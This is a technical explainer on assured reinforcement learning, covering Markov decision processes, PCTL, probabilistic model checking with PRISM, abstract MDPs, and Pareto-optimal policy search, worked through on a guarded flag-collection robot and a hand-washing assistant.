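# Abstract Markov decision processes and PCTL constraints for restricting reinforcement-learning agents

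## Markov decision processes, policies and PCTL

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. An engineer sets the rewards as numbers, for instance plus one for each item that a robot collects and minus one for losing the robot, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total. But the robot's owner may want it to return from at least 75 per cent of its missions, which is a limit on a probability and is awkward to express through rewards.

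Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* that an agent maximises its reward and does not keep it within a set range. The engineer can increase the penalty for a loss, train again, count how often the robot returns, and adjust. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason (2018) calls this search for the right magnitudes impractical and adds that it may not succeed. In the team's test with a simulated robot, ordinary learning produced behaviour that reached the exit with probability 0.72, below the 0.75 that the owner required. That result is weak evidence on its own, because the learner had not converged even over a billion practice missions, and Mason grants that much longer training might have met the requirement. Meeting it would still have been a coincidence, because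 the best behaviour under a given set of rewards need not have the required probability of return.

Mason, Calinescu, Daniel Kudenko and Alec Banks developed assured reinforcement learning (ARL) at the University of York and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Before any learning starts, an engineer builds a small model of the environment by hand, in which a whole room may be one state and "go to the next room" one action. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities on such models, then tests candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) against requirements written in the formal language PCTL. The owner picks one of the policies that pass. During training, the software removes every action that contradicts the chosen policy, and the agent learns by reward among the remaining actions.

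### Markov decision processes and policies

Both the small model and the environment in which the agent learns are Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the past matters, the engineer has to include it in the state. For example, the state of a robot that collects flags must include the flags it already holds.

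*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, uses a four-state MDP, small enough to solve on paper, to model a system performing a task. The only action in the state *start* leads to the state *ready*, where the system can choose a safe or a risky procedure. The safe procedure leads to *success* with probability 0.3, to *failure* with probability 0.1, and back to *start* with probability 0.6. The risky procedure leads to *success* or *failure* with probability 0.5 each. Once the system reaches *success* or *failure*, it stays there.

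A policy determines which action to take at *ready*. The verification literature also calls it a strategy, scheduler or adversary. A deterministic policy selects one action, while a randomised policy assigns a probability to each available action. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier states and actions.

These distinctions can change what is achievable. Suppose the system has only four steps, enough for two attempts. There are two memoryless deterministic policies. "Always safe" succeeds in time with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, and "always risky" succeeds with probability 0.5. A memoryless policy that chooses randomly between the two procedures at *ready*, with suitable probabilities, reaches about 0.52. A policy with memory can use the safe procedure on the first attempt and the risky one on the second,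 which gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Under a fixed policy π no choices remain, only chance, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain: the chain that the policy induces. For a memoryless policy its transition probabilities are

P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′),

that is, the average of the transition probabilities of the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one. A fair coin between the two procedures gives a chain that moves from *ready* to *start* with probability 0.3, to *success* with 0.4 and to *failure* with 0.3. If the policy depends on the history, the states of the chain are whole histories, of which there are infinitely many, although a policy with a finite memory still allows an equivalent finite chain. "The probability of success" has no single value in an MDP with real choices. It has a value in each induced chain, and a lowest and a highest value across all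 of them.

### Q-learning

When T and R are known, a computer can work out the best policy directly. A reinforcement-learning agent usually does not know them and has to learn from the steps it takes. Q-learning, the standard method and the one that the York experiments build on, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state and action. The number estimates the total future reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When action a in state s has earned reward r and led to s′, the agent corrects the entry:

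Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ).

The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old estimate. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The York experiments start with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. With these values, if the old estimate is 0, the reward is 1 and the best action in the new state has a value of 2, the updated estimate is 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 2) = 0.298.

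To explore, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest table entry. If it keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the table converges to the true values, and the highest entry in each state marks an optimal action. Each entry is an expectation, so a certain loss of 1 lowers it by the same amount as a one-in-ten chance of losing 10. An owner who cares how often the loss happens therefore cannot read that frequency from the table or use the table to limit it.

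### PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a language in which such limits can be stated exactly. Its formulas refer to labels on the states, such as *goal* or *success*. A state formula Φ is true or false in a state. A path formula ψ is true or false of a path, meaning one infinite run of the process. The grammar is short:

```
Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈p [ψ]
ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ
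```

Here a is a label, p a probability, k a number of steps, and ⋈ one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. "Or" and "implies" can be defined using "not" and "and". An extension adds an operator R for expected rewards. The table gives the meanings on a single Markov chain. Those for rewards follow *Reward-based properties*, a page in the manual of PRISM, the most common model checker in this field.

| Formula | Reading |
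|---|---|
| X Φ | Φ holds in the next state |
| Φ₁ U Φ₂ | Φ₂ holds at some point, and Φ₁ holds at every step before it |
| Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ | the same, with Φ₂ holding within k steps |
| F Φ | Φ holds at some point (short for true U Φ) |
| G Φ | Φ holds at every step |
| P≥p [ψ] | the paths from this state that satisfy ψ have total probability at least p |
| R>r [F Φ] | the expected reward collected before Φ first holds is more than r |
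| R>r [C≤k] | the expected reward over the first k steps is more than r |
| R>r [C] | the expected reward over the whole infinite run is more than r |
| R>r [I=k] | the expected reward of the state at step k is more than r |
| R>r [S] | the long-run average reward is more than r |

PCTL expresses "the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.75" as P≥0.75 [F goal], and "the robot reaches the goal without entering room A with probability at least 0.95" as P≥0.95 [¬roomA U goal]. The grammar has no G operator, but P≥p [G Φ] means the same as P≤1−p [F ¬Φ]. For example, requiring Φ to always hold with probability at least 0.9 is the same as requiring that ¬Φ occur at some point with probability at most 0.1. The model checker returns the probability when a question mark replaces the bound, as in P=? [F goal].

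Because P [ψ] is a state formula, it can be nested inside another one. Forejt and colleagues give the example of a system that, whenever it is down, must almost surely reach a state from which it has a greater than 99 per cent chance of running for 100 time units without interruption. The inner formula defines the states that the outer formula requires the system to reach.

### Computing a probability

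Under the policy "always safe" in the four-state example, the system succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.3, on the second with 0.6 × 0.3, on the third with 0.6² × 0.3, and so on. These probabilities sum to 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. Two equations give the same answer. Let x be the probability of ever reaching *success* from *start*, and y the probability from *ready*. Then x = y, since *start* always leads to *ready*, and y = 0.6x + 0.3, so 0.4x = 0.3 and x = 0.75. Under "always risky", the probability of reaching *success* is 0.5.

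The state *failure* leads only to itself, so its equation sets its value equal to itself, and any number satisfies that. A model checker therefore first searches the model's graph for states with no path to the target and sets their values to 0.

Comparing policies one by one is hopeless in a larger model, where their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Value iteration finds the maximum without listing them. It gives the target the value 1 and every other state 0, and then updates all the states again and again. The new value of a state is the highest, over its actions, of the average value of the next state:

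xₙ(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · xₙ₋₁(s′).

In the example only two values change:

| Round | *start* | *ready* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.7176 | 0.7176 |
| 23 | 0.74849 | 0.74909 |

After n rounds, the value of a state is the highest achievable probability of success within n steps. The 0.6 for *start* in round 4 comes from the policy with memory that tries the safe procedure once and then the risky one. As the number of rounds grows, the values approach 0.75. Memory is not needed to optimize the probability of ever reaching a target, because some deterministic, memoryless policy always attains the maximum and another attains the minimum. Here "always safe" attains the maximum.

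Forejt and colleagues stop this calculation when no value changes by more than 0.001 in a round, but they warn that this test does not guarantee an answer within 0.001 of the true value. The value for *start* is off by 0.00151. This error matters only when the owner's limit is close to the true value. For instance, checking the iterated value of 0.74849 against a requirement of "at least 0.75" would reject a policy that meets the requirement exactly. Linear programming avoids this error, but it does not scale to the largest models. In the example, it finds the smallest x and y that satisfy x ≥ y, y ≥ 0.6x + 0.3 and y ≥ 0.5, and returns exactly 0.75.

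Probabilistic model checking, also known as quantitative verification, does this kind of computation for whole PCTL formulas. The program PRISM implements it for Markov chains, MDPs and several related models. Forejt and colleagues report that value iteration took 16.6 seconds for one property of a model with 1.87 million states, but more than six minutes for a property of a model with only 166,000, where the values converged slowly. Size alone therefore does not rule the technique out. Model checking also needs every transition probability, and these are seldom known for a learning agent's environment, which is one reason to build a smaller model of the parts that are known.

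### One policy for the whole formula

Over an MDP, PCTL normally quantifies over all policies. P≥0.75 [F success] is true in *start* only if every policy succeeds with probability at least 0.75. It is false because "always risky" succeeds with probability 0.5. This reading is right when an opponent or an unknown environment makes the choices. Someone designing a controller instead wants to know whether at least one suitable policy exists. For a single requirement, negation can express this. ¬P<0.75 [F success] means that at least one policy succeeds with probability at least 0.75, and it is true because "always safe" reaches 0.75.

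This method fails for nested formulas. A model checker evaluates the inner formula first, labels the states where it holds, and treats these labels like any others when it computes the outer probability. It maximizes or minimizes over policies separately for each P operator, so the policy behind the inner result may differ from the policy behind the outer one.

The four-state example is enough to produce a contradiction. Let the requirement be that the system reaches *success* with probability at least 0.75, and that whenever it is at *ready* on the way, its chance of succeeding on the very next step is at least 0.5:

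P≥0.75 [ (start ∨ P≥0.5 [X success]) U success ].

No policy meets this requirement, even with memory or randomisation. To satisfy the inner part on its first visit to *ready*, a policy must take the risky procedure with certainty, and its overall chance of success is then 0.5. Checking each operator separately for the existence of a policy would wrongly pass the requirement, because the risky procedure satisfies the inner part at *ready* and the safe procedure attains 0.75 for the outer part.

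Policy synthesis, the task of constructing a policy that satisfies a formula, therefore uses a stricter reading, in which the same policy must be used for every probability operator in the formula. Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026) state this explicitly in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017) explains that this is difficult for an algorithm because, when it reaches an inner P formula, the formula's truth depends on a policy that the algorithm has not yet computed.

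Making the inner part of a nested formula as safe as possible can cause the outer part to fail. Ohlmann and colleagues give an example with two routes. The process must, with probability at least 7/12, always remain in states from which it has at least a 7/12 chance of never meeting a bad state. The safer route avoids bad states with probability 3/4, but it fails the requirement because half of its runs pass through a state from which that chance is only 1/2. The other route avoids bad states with probability only 2/3, but it passes because all the runs that avoid them stay in states that meet the 7/12 threshold, and 2/3 exceeds 7/12.

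ARL avoids this ambiguity by fixing a complete policy for the small model before it calls the model checker. PRISM then receives a Markov chain, which has no choices left to make, so a nested formula has only one meaning. However, ARL must search through candidate policies, and synthesis is computationally hard in general.

### Rewards when the target may be missed

The operator R [F Φ] concerns the expected reward collected on the way to Φ, but some runs may never reach Φ, so a convention has to set their reward. PRISM treats it as infinite. Its developers had quantities such as time in mind, which keep accumulating on a run that never reaches Φ. The expectation is therefore infinite whenever the probability of missing Φ is above zero. In an MDP, the maximum expected reward to a target is finite only if every policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the minimum is finite only if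 some policy does.

In their example, Forejt and colleagues assign a cost of 5 to each safe attempt, including the step from *start*, and 8 to each risky one. "Always safe" makes 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average before it ends in success or failure, so its expected cost is 12.5. "Always risky" makes one attempt and costs 8. These are the values of R=? [F (success ∨ failure)], but R=? [F success] is infinite for both policies, since a quarter of the runs fail under one policy and half under the other. No policy therefore satisfies R≤20 [F success], and every policy satisfies R>2 [F success].

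Other conventions exist. *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems* (Chen, Forejt et al., 2013) defines three versions of the operator, which assign a run that misses the target an infinite reward, zero, or the reward it has accumulated. Infinity suits the expected time to finish a job. Zero suits maximising a reward without favouring runs that never end. The accumulated amount suits resource use, because resources are consumed whether or not the job is finished. In PRISM, the total reward R [C] is close to the third version, provided that every run ends in states that carry no further reward.

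If a mission can fail, the safe formulation is "reward until the mission ends", with a target that both success and failure lead to. The York publications are imprecise about this. Mason describes one of the robot's constraints as a reward greater than 2 "before the mission terminates" but writes it as R>2 [F goal]. PRISM defines that reward as infinite when the probability of reaching the goal is below 1, so any policy with some risk of capture would satisfy the constraint. The model code in the thesis gives the reward on a separate step, as the robot enters a common final state after reaching the goal or being caught, so the target has to be that final state. The published results fit this reading, because Mason reports an expected reward of 2.85 for a policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.9, and PRISM would have returned infinity if the target were *goal*.

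## Building the abstract model

Assured reinforcement learning uses two models of the same environment. The agent learns in the concrete MDP, while PRISM computes probabilities on the abstract MDP (AMDP), a small model built by the engineer. Whether these probabilities also hold in the concrete MDP depends on how the engineer groups the states in the AMDP and where its numbers come from.

### States, options and weights

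A function z assigns each concrete state s to an abstract state z(s). In a building divided into grid squares, z can map all the squares of one room to the single state "RoomB". The actions of the AMDP are options, such as "go to RoomB", each of which stands for as many single steps as the agent needs. Mason and colleagues define the abstract transition and reward functions as weighted sums, following a 2007 paper by Marthi:

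T̄(s̄, o, s̄′) = Σ_{s : z(s) = s̄} w_s · Σ_{s′ : z(s′) = s̄′} P(s′ | s, o)

R̄(s̄, o) = Σ_{s : z(s) = s̄} w_s · R(s, o)

Here P(s′ | s, o) is the probability that option o, started in the concrete state s, ends in s′. The inner sum is the probability of reaching the abstract state s̄′ from s, and the outer sum averages this probability over the concrete states in s̄. The weight w_s is the expected frequency of s among the visits to its abstract state, so the weights within one abstract state add up to 1.

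Suppose a hall has two squares, and the option "go through the door" succeeds with probability 0.9 from the near square and 0.7 from the far one. If the agent starts from the near square three times out of four, the abstract probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85. If it starts from the far square three times out of four, the abstract probability is 0.75. An owner who requires at least 0.8 would accept the option in the first case and reject it in the second.

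How often the agent starts from each square depends on how it enters the hall, and therefore on its policy. But the engineer builds the AMDP to find a policy, and weights that suit one candidate can be wrong for the next. Averaging also discards the agent's history, so the AMDP gives a 0.85 chance of success on every visit, even when the agent has just arrived at the near square and its chance is 0.9.

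The weights have no effect if, for every option and destination, the inner sum is the same for all concrete states in a group. If those states also share their labels and rewards, merging them does not change the probabilities or expected rewards that PRISM computes for a policy over options. The verification literature calls such states bisimilar.

P(s′ | s, o) is a further difficulty because it depends on how the agent carries out the option, which in ARL the agent learns only after the engineer has finished the AMDP. In both of its case studies, the York team entered the abstract probabilities by hand, using the values it expected for a fully trained agent, instead of computing the weighted sums.

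### The guarded flag collection

The first case study extends a benchmark from 1998 in which an agent learns to collect flags in a building. The York version has two halls, five rooms, six flags and a goal area. The robot starts in HallA, which leads to RoomA, RoomD and HallB. HallB leads to RoomB and RoomC, and RoomE lies behind RoomC. The robot can reach the goal only through RoomD. Rooms A to D each hold the flag with the same letter, and RoomE holds flags E and F.

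Cameras watch four of the doorways. If a camera detects the robot, the mission ends in capture. Each of these doorways has a part in direct view of the camera, a part in partial view and a nearly hidden part, with these probabilities of detection per crossing:

| Doorway | Direct | Partial | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallA – RoomA | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| HallB – RoomB | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| HallB – RoomC | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
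| RoomC – RoomE | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The owner wants the robot back, but a robot that avoids every camera brings home only flag D. Mason therefore sets two constraints and two objectives:

- C1: the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.75, or P≥0.75 [F goal].
- C2: the expected reward by the end of the mission is greater than 2, written R>2 [F goal].
- O1: maximise the probability of reaching the goal, P=? [F goal].
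- O2: maximise the expected reward, R=? [F goal].

Each flag is worth 1, and so is reaching the goal.

The concrete MDP has 14,976 states, or 234 × 64, where 64 is the number of combinations of six flags (2⁶) and 234 is presumably the number of robot positions. The AMDP keeps all 64 combinations but reduces the positions to the seven halls and rooms, which gives 7 × 64 = 448 states. It has to keep the flags because both the reward and the policy's choices depend on them.

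For each camera, the AMDP includes only the probability of detection in the hidden view. Mason's reason is that a trained robot will have learned to cross where detection is least likely. These probabilities are therefore accurate only for a robot that has learned this.

The PRISM file describes a Markov chain in which parameters represent the policy's choices. Its variables are the robot's position, one true-or-false variable per flag, and one for capture. Each command consists of a condition and the possible outcomes with their probabilities. For example, if the robot is free, in HallA and without flags, and parameter w1 equals 1, then with probability 0.94 it moves to RoomA and gains flag A, and with probability 0.06 a camera catches it. If w1 equals 2, the robot goes to RoomD and gains flag D. Capture and success both lead to the same final state, where the robot receives the reward.

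The model is simple enough to check one policy by hand. Suppose the robot fetches flag D, goes through both halls to RoomB, takes flag B, and returns through RoomD to the goal. It crosses one guarded doorway twice and gets through both times with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, for a reward of 3. The camera catches it on the way in, when it holds one flag, with probability 0.05, and on the way out, when it holds two, with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The expected reward is 0.9025 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.0475 × 2 ≈ 2.85. The success probability and expected reward agree with Mason's figures for the policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.9. The printed code includes a capture probability for two unguarded doorways but doesn't give its value, which must be zero for the results to match.

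The same route shows two differences between the York publications. Mason and colleagues (2017) word C2 as "more than two flags". On this route the robot never holds more than two, yet it satisfies the formula because reaching the goal adds 1. They also state that in training a captured robot loses its flags and receives −1, so the route would earn 0.9025 × 3 − 0.0975 = 2.61 on average. The reward in C2 differs from this training reward because the AMDP lets a captured robot keep the value of its flags and has no penalty. PRISM's reward structures do not allow negative numbers in any case.

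An abstract policy picks one option in each abstract state. Rooms A, B and E have a single doorway and need no decision. HallA and HallB have three options each, and RoomC and RoomD have two. (Mason's text mentions up to four, but the code has at most three.) With one parameter for each of these four places and each of the 64 flag combinations, the model has 4 × 64 = 256 parameters, and the number of abstract policies is

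(3 × 3 × 2 × 2)⁶⁴ = 36⁶⁴ = 6¹²⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁹⁹.

Far fewer of them differ in behaviour. In the code the robot always gains flags E and F together, so half of the 64 combinations never occur and their parameters have no effect. That alone reduces the count to 6⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁴⁹, which is still too many to check one by one.

### The hand-washing assistant

The second case study adapts a system that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. The user has to turn on the tap, wet their hands, apply soap, rinse and dry, but may repeat a step or do one at the wrong time. The system can stay silent, speak a prompt or call the caregiver. It learns which voice works best for the user, choosing among combinations of gender, three degrees of sternness and three volumes.

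The AMDP has two variables, the stage of the task (13 stages, numbered 0 to 12) and the number of mistakes. Each stage except the final one has a threshold, and the assistant prompts once the number of mistakes reaches it. Another parameter sets how many mistakes lead the assistant to call the caregiver. This gives 13 parameters in Mason's thesis, but the 2017 paper counts only the 12 thresholds. Using thresholds keeps the number of policies small, but it excludes any policy that would prompt after three mistakes and stay silent after four at the same stage.

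Every stage has one set of transition probabilities without a prompt and another with the best prompt. At the start, for example, the user makes a mistake with probability 0.36 if the assistant is silent and 0.0864 if it prompts. The model leaves out the inferior voices, as with the cameras' hidden views, because the agent should learn to avoid them. Mason chose the probabilities based on each subtask's complexity, so the case study tests the method but provides no evidence about real patients.

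The constraints require the caregiver to be called in between 5 and 20 per cent of hand-washings, or once every one to four days at five washes a day. Within that range, the objectives are to minimise the expected number of prompts, as a measure of distress, and the probability of calling the caregiver. In training, the agent also receives a reward of 500 for completing the task and −300 for calling the caregiver. The AMDP omits both rewards because no constraint or objective refers to them.

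### What the engineer must know and may leave out

For the flag task, the engineer must know which rooms connect, which room holds which flag, where the cameras are, and how likely each camera is to detect a robot that crosses in the best place. The engineer doesn't need to know where a flag lies within a room or which part of a doorway is hidden, because the agent learns this itself. Mason assumes that the knowledge in the AMDP is accurate and includes everything relevant to the constraints. ARL can't enforce any constraints without prior knowledge.

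The engineer may drop a feature if its value does not affect the labels, rewards and transition probabilities on which the formulas depend. For C1 and C2, the engineer may drop the robot's square within a room, because the robot cannot be captured inside a room and can reach the doorway from any square in it.

A new requirement can make an abstract model too coarse. If the owner limited battery use, the distance to the door would matter, and one state per room would no longer be enough. Time limits also depend on the abstraction, because they count abstract steps. In the flag model, F≤20 goal means "within 20 changes of room" and doesn't limit the number of single moves. In the hand-washing model, each abstract step is one subtask, so the eight-step limit that Mason and colleagues suggest as an extension limits the number of subtasks, as intended. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement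 Learning Policies* (2026) finds that most verification methods for learned policies work on abstractions, and that interpreting their guarantees requires knowing what each abstraction preserves.

Building the model is also laborious. The PRISM file for seven halls and rooms is 947 lines long, and Mason leaves the automatic generation of AMDPs to future research.

### Bounds instead of averages

Automatic methods have the same problem as the weighted sum, because the concrete states in a group usually behave differently. Many methods use bounds instead of an average. In an interval MDP, each transition has a minimum and a maximum probability. For the door in the two-square hall, the interval is 0.7 to 0.9 whatever the agent's policy, and a model checker can compute the result for the least favourable values. This needs no weights, but the result is conservative. Under a requirement of 0.8,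 the option now fails even if the agent nearly always starts from the near square.

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of which features to drop. Its example is an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. The method first computes how likely each state is to satisfy or violate the property. It then searches for the smallest sets of conditions, such as "battery at least 3", that are enough to put a state in a given class, and merges the states that meet the same conditions.

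Schmidt and colleagues compared three ways of filling in the abstract transitions: a weighted average, intervals, and a game in which an opponent picks the concrete state within each group. The game performed best. One advantage is that the opponent must choose a state that exists, whereas the worst case within a set of intervals may combine probabilities that no single state has. On many models, the policies from the small abstractions were close to optimal in the original MDP. The method does not yet replace the engineer in ARL, because it has to analyse the whole concrete MDP first. However, conditions found on a small version of a problem often carried over to larger ones.

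### Abstractions of trained neural controllers

Once training is over, the policy is known, and the abstraction only has to describe its behaviour. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build such an abstraction for neural networks that control systems with continuous states, such as a pendulum. The physics is known and deterministic, and randomness comes from faults, such as an action that sometimes fails or executes twice. Each abstract state is a box with one interval for each variable. The algorithm divides each box into parts so that the network selects the same action throughout each part.

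The choices in the resulting MDP represent which part of the box the system might be in, instead of the controller's decisions. Maximising over these choices gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

A network that chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that vary from state to state, requires intervals as well. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) compute the lowest and highest probability of each action within a region. They split the region until the gap between the two falls below a threshold. Smaller regions give tighter bounds and larger models, as three of their results for one cruise controller over seven steps show:

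| Shape of regions | Largest gap allowed | Merges contained regions | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

The controller is the same in all three rows, so an engineer who saw only the first row might reject a controller that fails in at most 3.1 per cent of cases. The method is also limited to short horizons. With three hours of computing time, Bacci and Parker could usually check horizons of at most 6 to 20 steps.

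Another approach builds the abstraction into training. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, feed the network a box of states instead of the exact state. A car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01 is entered as "position 0 to 0.2, velocity 0 to 0.02". The network must then take the same action everywhere in the box, which leaves a finite system that a model checker can handle. Finer boxes led to better control, but verification took more computation. The properties checked carry no probabilities, so this method could not check a limit such as C1.

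### Abstractions learned from data

The methods for trained controllers still need a model of the environment. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that needs only a simulator and a Lipschitz constant L. Under the same input and random disturbance, two states are, after one step, at most L times as far apart as they were before. Without some limit of this kind, a finite number of samples would give no information about the states between them.

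DARSY samples transitions from the simulator, turns the counts into confidence intervals, and uses the Lipschitz constant to make the intervals valid for every state in a group. It then computes a policy for the worst case in the resulting interval MDP and a lower bound λ on the probability that the policy meets the requirement. The user chooses a small number β, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − β over the random samples. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* combined the same techniques earlier, in 2025.

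The flag task shows roughly how many samples this takes. Suppose an engineer simulates 100 crossings of the doorway to RoomB and counts five captures. The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval, the type DARSY uses, runs from about 0.016 to 0.113. In the worst case, the route through RoomB succeeds with probability 0.887² ≈ 0.79, compared with the true 0.90. With 500 captures in 10,000 crossings, the worst-case probability rises to about 0.89.

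A model with one table entry per state and action multiplies this effort. It would estimate the risk at RoomB's door separately for each of the 64 flag combinations, although the flags don't affect the camera. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* reduces the data and storage needed by estimating transitions for separate state variables. Another problem is that the Lipschitz constant can enlarge the set of reachable states so much that the model includes transitions that never occurred in the data, as *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains.

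DARSY could handle C1 but not the whole flag task. Its requirements concern the probability of a single event that a finite run can confirm, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. They don't cover expected rewards, as in C2, or nested PCTL formulas. The tool also merges states but doesn't combine sequences of actions, so an engineer would still have to define options such as "go to RoomB".

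All these guarantees require that the intervals contain the true probabilities. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) drops this condition. It uses an interval MDP only as a heuristic for designing a policy, then derives a guarantee for the finished policy from the data. An inaccurate abstraction may lead to a poor policy, but it does not invalidate the guarantee. ARL has no such separate guarantee, so the accuracy of its verified probabilities depends on the accuracy of the AMDP.

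## Finding abstract policies and the Pareto-optimal set

Once the AMDP is built, ARL has to find abstract policies that meet the constraints and do well on the objectives. Flag collection has too many policies to check them all, so the York algorithm tests a sample with PRISM and keeps the best.

### The synthesis algorithm

Mason and colleagues start with an empty set of policies and repeat four steps:

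1. Draw one or more candidate policies.
2. Check each candidate against every constraint in PRISM, and discard it if it violates any of them.
3. Compute the value of every objective for the remaining candidates.
4. Compare each remaining candidate with the policies already in the set. Remove every policy that the candidate dominates, and add the candidate unless a policy in the set dominates it.

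The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when several rounds in a row leave the set unchanged. The algorithm does not specify how to draw candidates. The team mentions random search, hill climbing (making small changes to a policy and keeping the improvements) and genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good policies. Both case studies used random search, with every value of a parameter equally likely.

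To define dominance, let V_o(π) be the value of objective o under policy π, with the sign reversed for anything to be minimised, so that higher is always better. Policy π₁ dominates policy π₂ if

V_o(π₁) ≥ V_o(π₂) for every objective o, and V_o(π₁) > V_o(π₂) for at least one.

A policy is Pareto-optimal within a set if no policy in that set dominates it. For example, a policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and earns a reward of 3 dominates one that has the same probability but earns 2.5. If the second policy instead reached the goal with probability 0.9, neither would dominate the other, and the owner would have to choose between safety and reward. The values of the Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front.

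Because dominance is transitive, the algorithm can safely discard a dominated policy. Any later candidate that the discarded policy would have dominated is also dominated by a policy still in the set. The final front therefore depends on which policies the search draws, not on their order.

### What the searches found

Mason ran both searches on a laptop processor:

| | Flag collection | Hand-washing |
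|---|---|---|
| Policies drawn | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total time | 45.3 minutes | 114 seconds |
| Average time per policy | 272 ms | 11.4 ms |
| Distinct safe results | 14 | 786 |
| First safe policy | draw 47, after 12.8 seconds | draw 4, after 0.05 seconds |
| Last new safe result | draw 1,762, after 8 minutes | draw 9,977 |
| Time to extract the front | 2 ms | 132 ms |

Model checking takes nearly all the time, and comparing the policies takes very little. In flag collection, the last 8,238 draws produced no new results. In hand-washing, new results were still appearing at the end, so a longer search would probably have found more.

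Mason and colleagues report that 14 of the 10,000 policies satisfied the constraints, and they cite this rarity to explain why ordinary learning failed to satisfy them. The actual share of safe policies was higher. Mason explains in the thesis that the search found further safe policies but discarded them because their values equalled those of an earlier one, so the 14 are distinct pairs of success probability and reward.

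### The flag-collection routes by hand

Mason picked three policies from the flag-collection front for the learning experiments, and their values are simple to reconstruct. Under a deterministic policy, the robot follows a fixed route until it reaches the goal or a camera catches it. Its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of getting through each guarded doorway on the route. In the AMDP, a captured robot keeps the value of the flags it has collected, so its expected reward is the sum of its probabilities of reaching each flag and the goal.

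On all three routes, the robot first fetches flag D, which adds 1 to the reward without risk. It then passes through the two halls to the guarded rooms and returns through RoomD to the goal.

The earlier calculation for the route through RoomB alone gave a success probability of 0.9025 and a reward of 2.85.

With RoomB and then RoomC, the robot makes four crossings. It gains the second guarded flag after three of them:

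- success: 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.8145
- reward: 1 + 0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ ≈ 3.62

With RoomC and RoomE, the robot passes RoomC's camera, then RoomE's camera, where it gains two flags at once, and then both cameras again on the way out:

- success: 0.95² × 0.93² ≈ 0.7806
- reward: 1 + 0.95 + 2 × (0.95 × 0.93) + 0.7806 ≈ 4.50

Mason reports these same values for policies A, B and C. They also confirm the order in which the robot collects the flags. If it collected flag D last on the RoomB route, its chance of success would be the same, but the reward would fall to 0.95 + 2 × 0.9025 ≈ 2.76, because a camera might catch it before it reached flag D.

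The same arithmetic covers every other selection of rooms. Each row gives the order with the highest reward:

| Rooms after RoomD | Success | Reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | violates C2, which requires more than 2 |
| B (or C) | 0.9025 | 2.85 | Mason's policy A |
| A | 0.8836 | 2.82 | dominated by A |
| B, C | 0.8145 | 3.62 | Mason's policy B |
| B (or C), A | 0.7974 | 3.60 | dominated by B |
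| C, E | 0.7806 | 4.50 | Mason's policy C |
| B, C, A | 0.7197 | 4.29 | violates C1 |
| C, E, B | 0.7045 | 5.16 | violates C1 |
| C, E, A | 0.6897 | 5.14 | violates C1 |
| C, E, B, A | 0.6225 | 5.74 | violates C1 |

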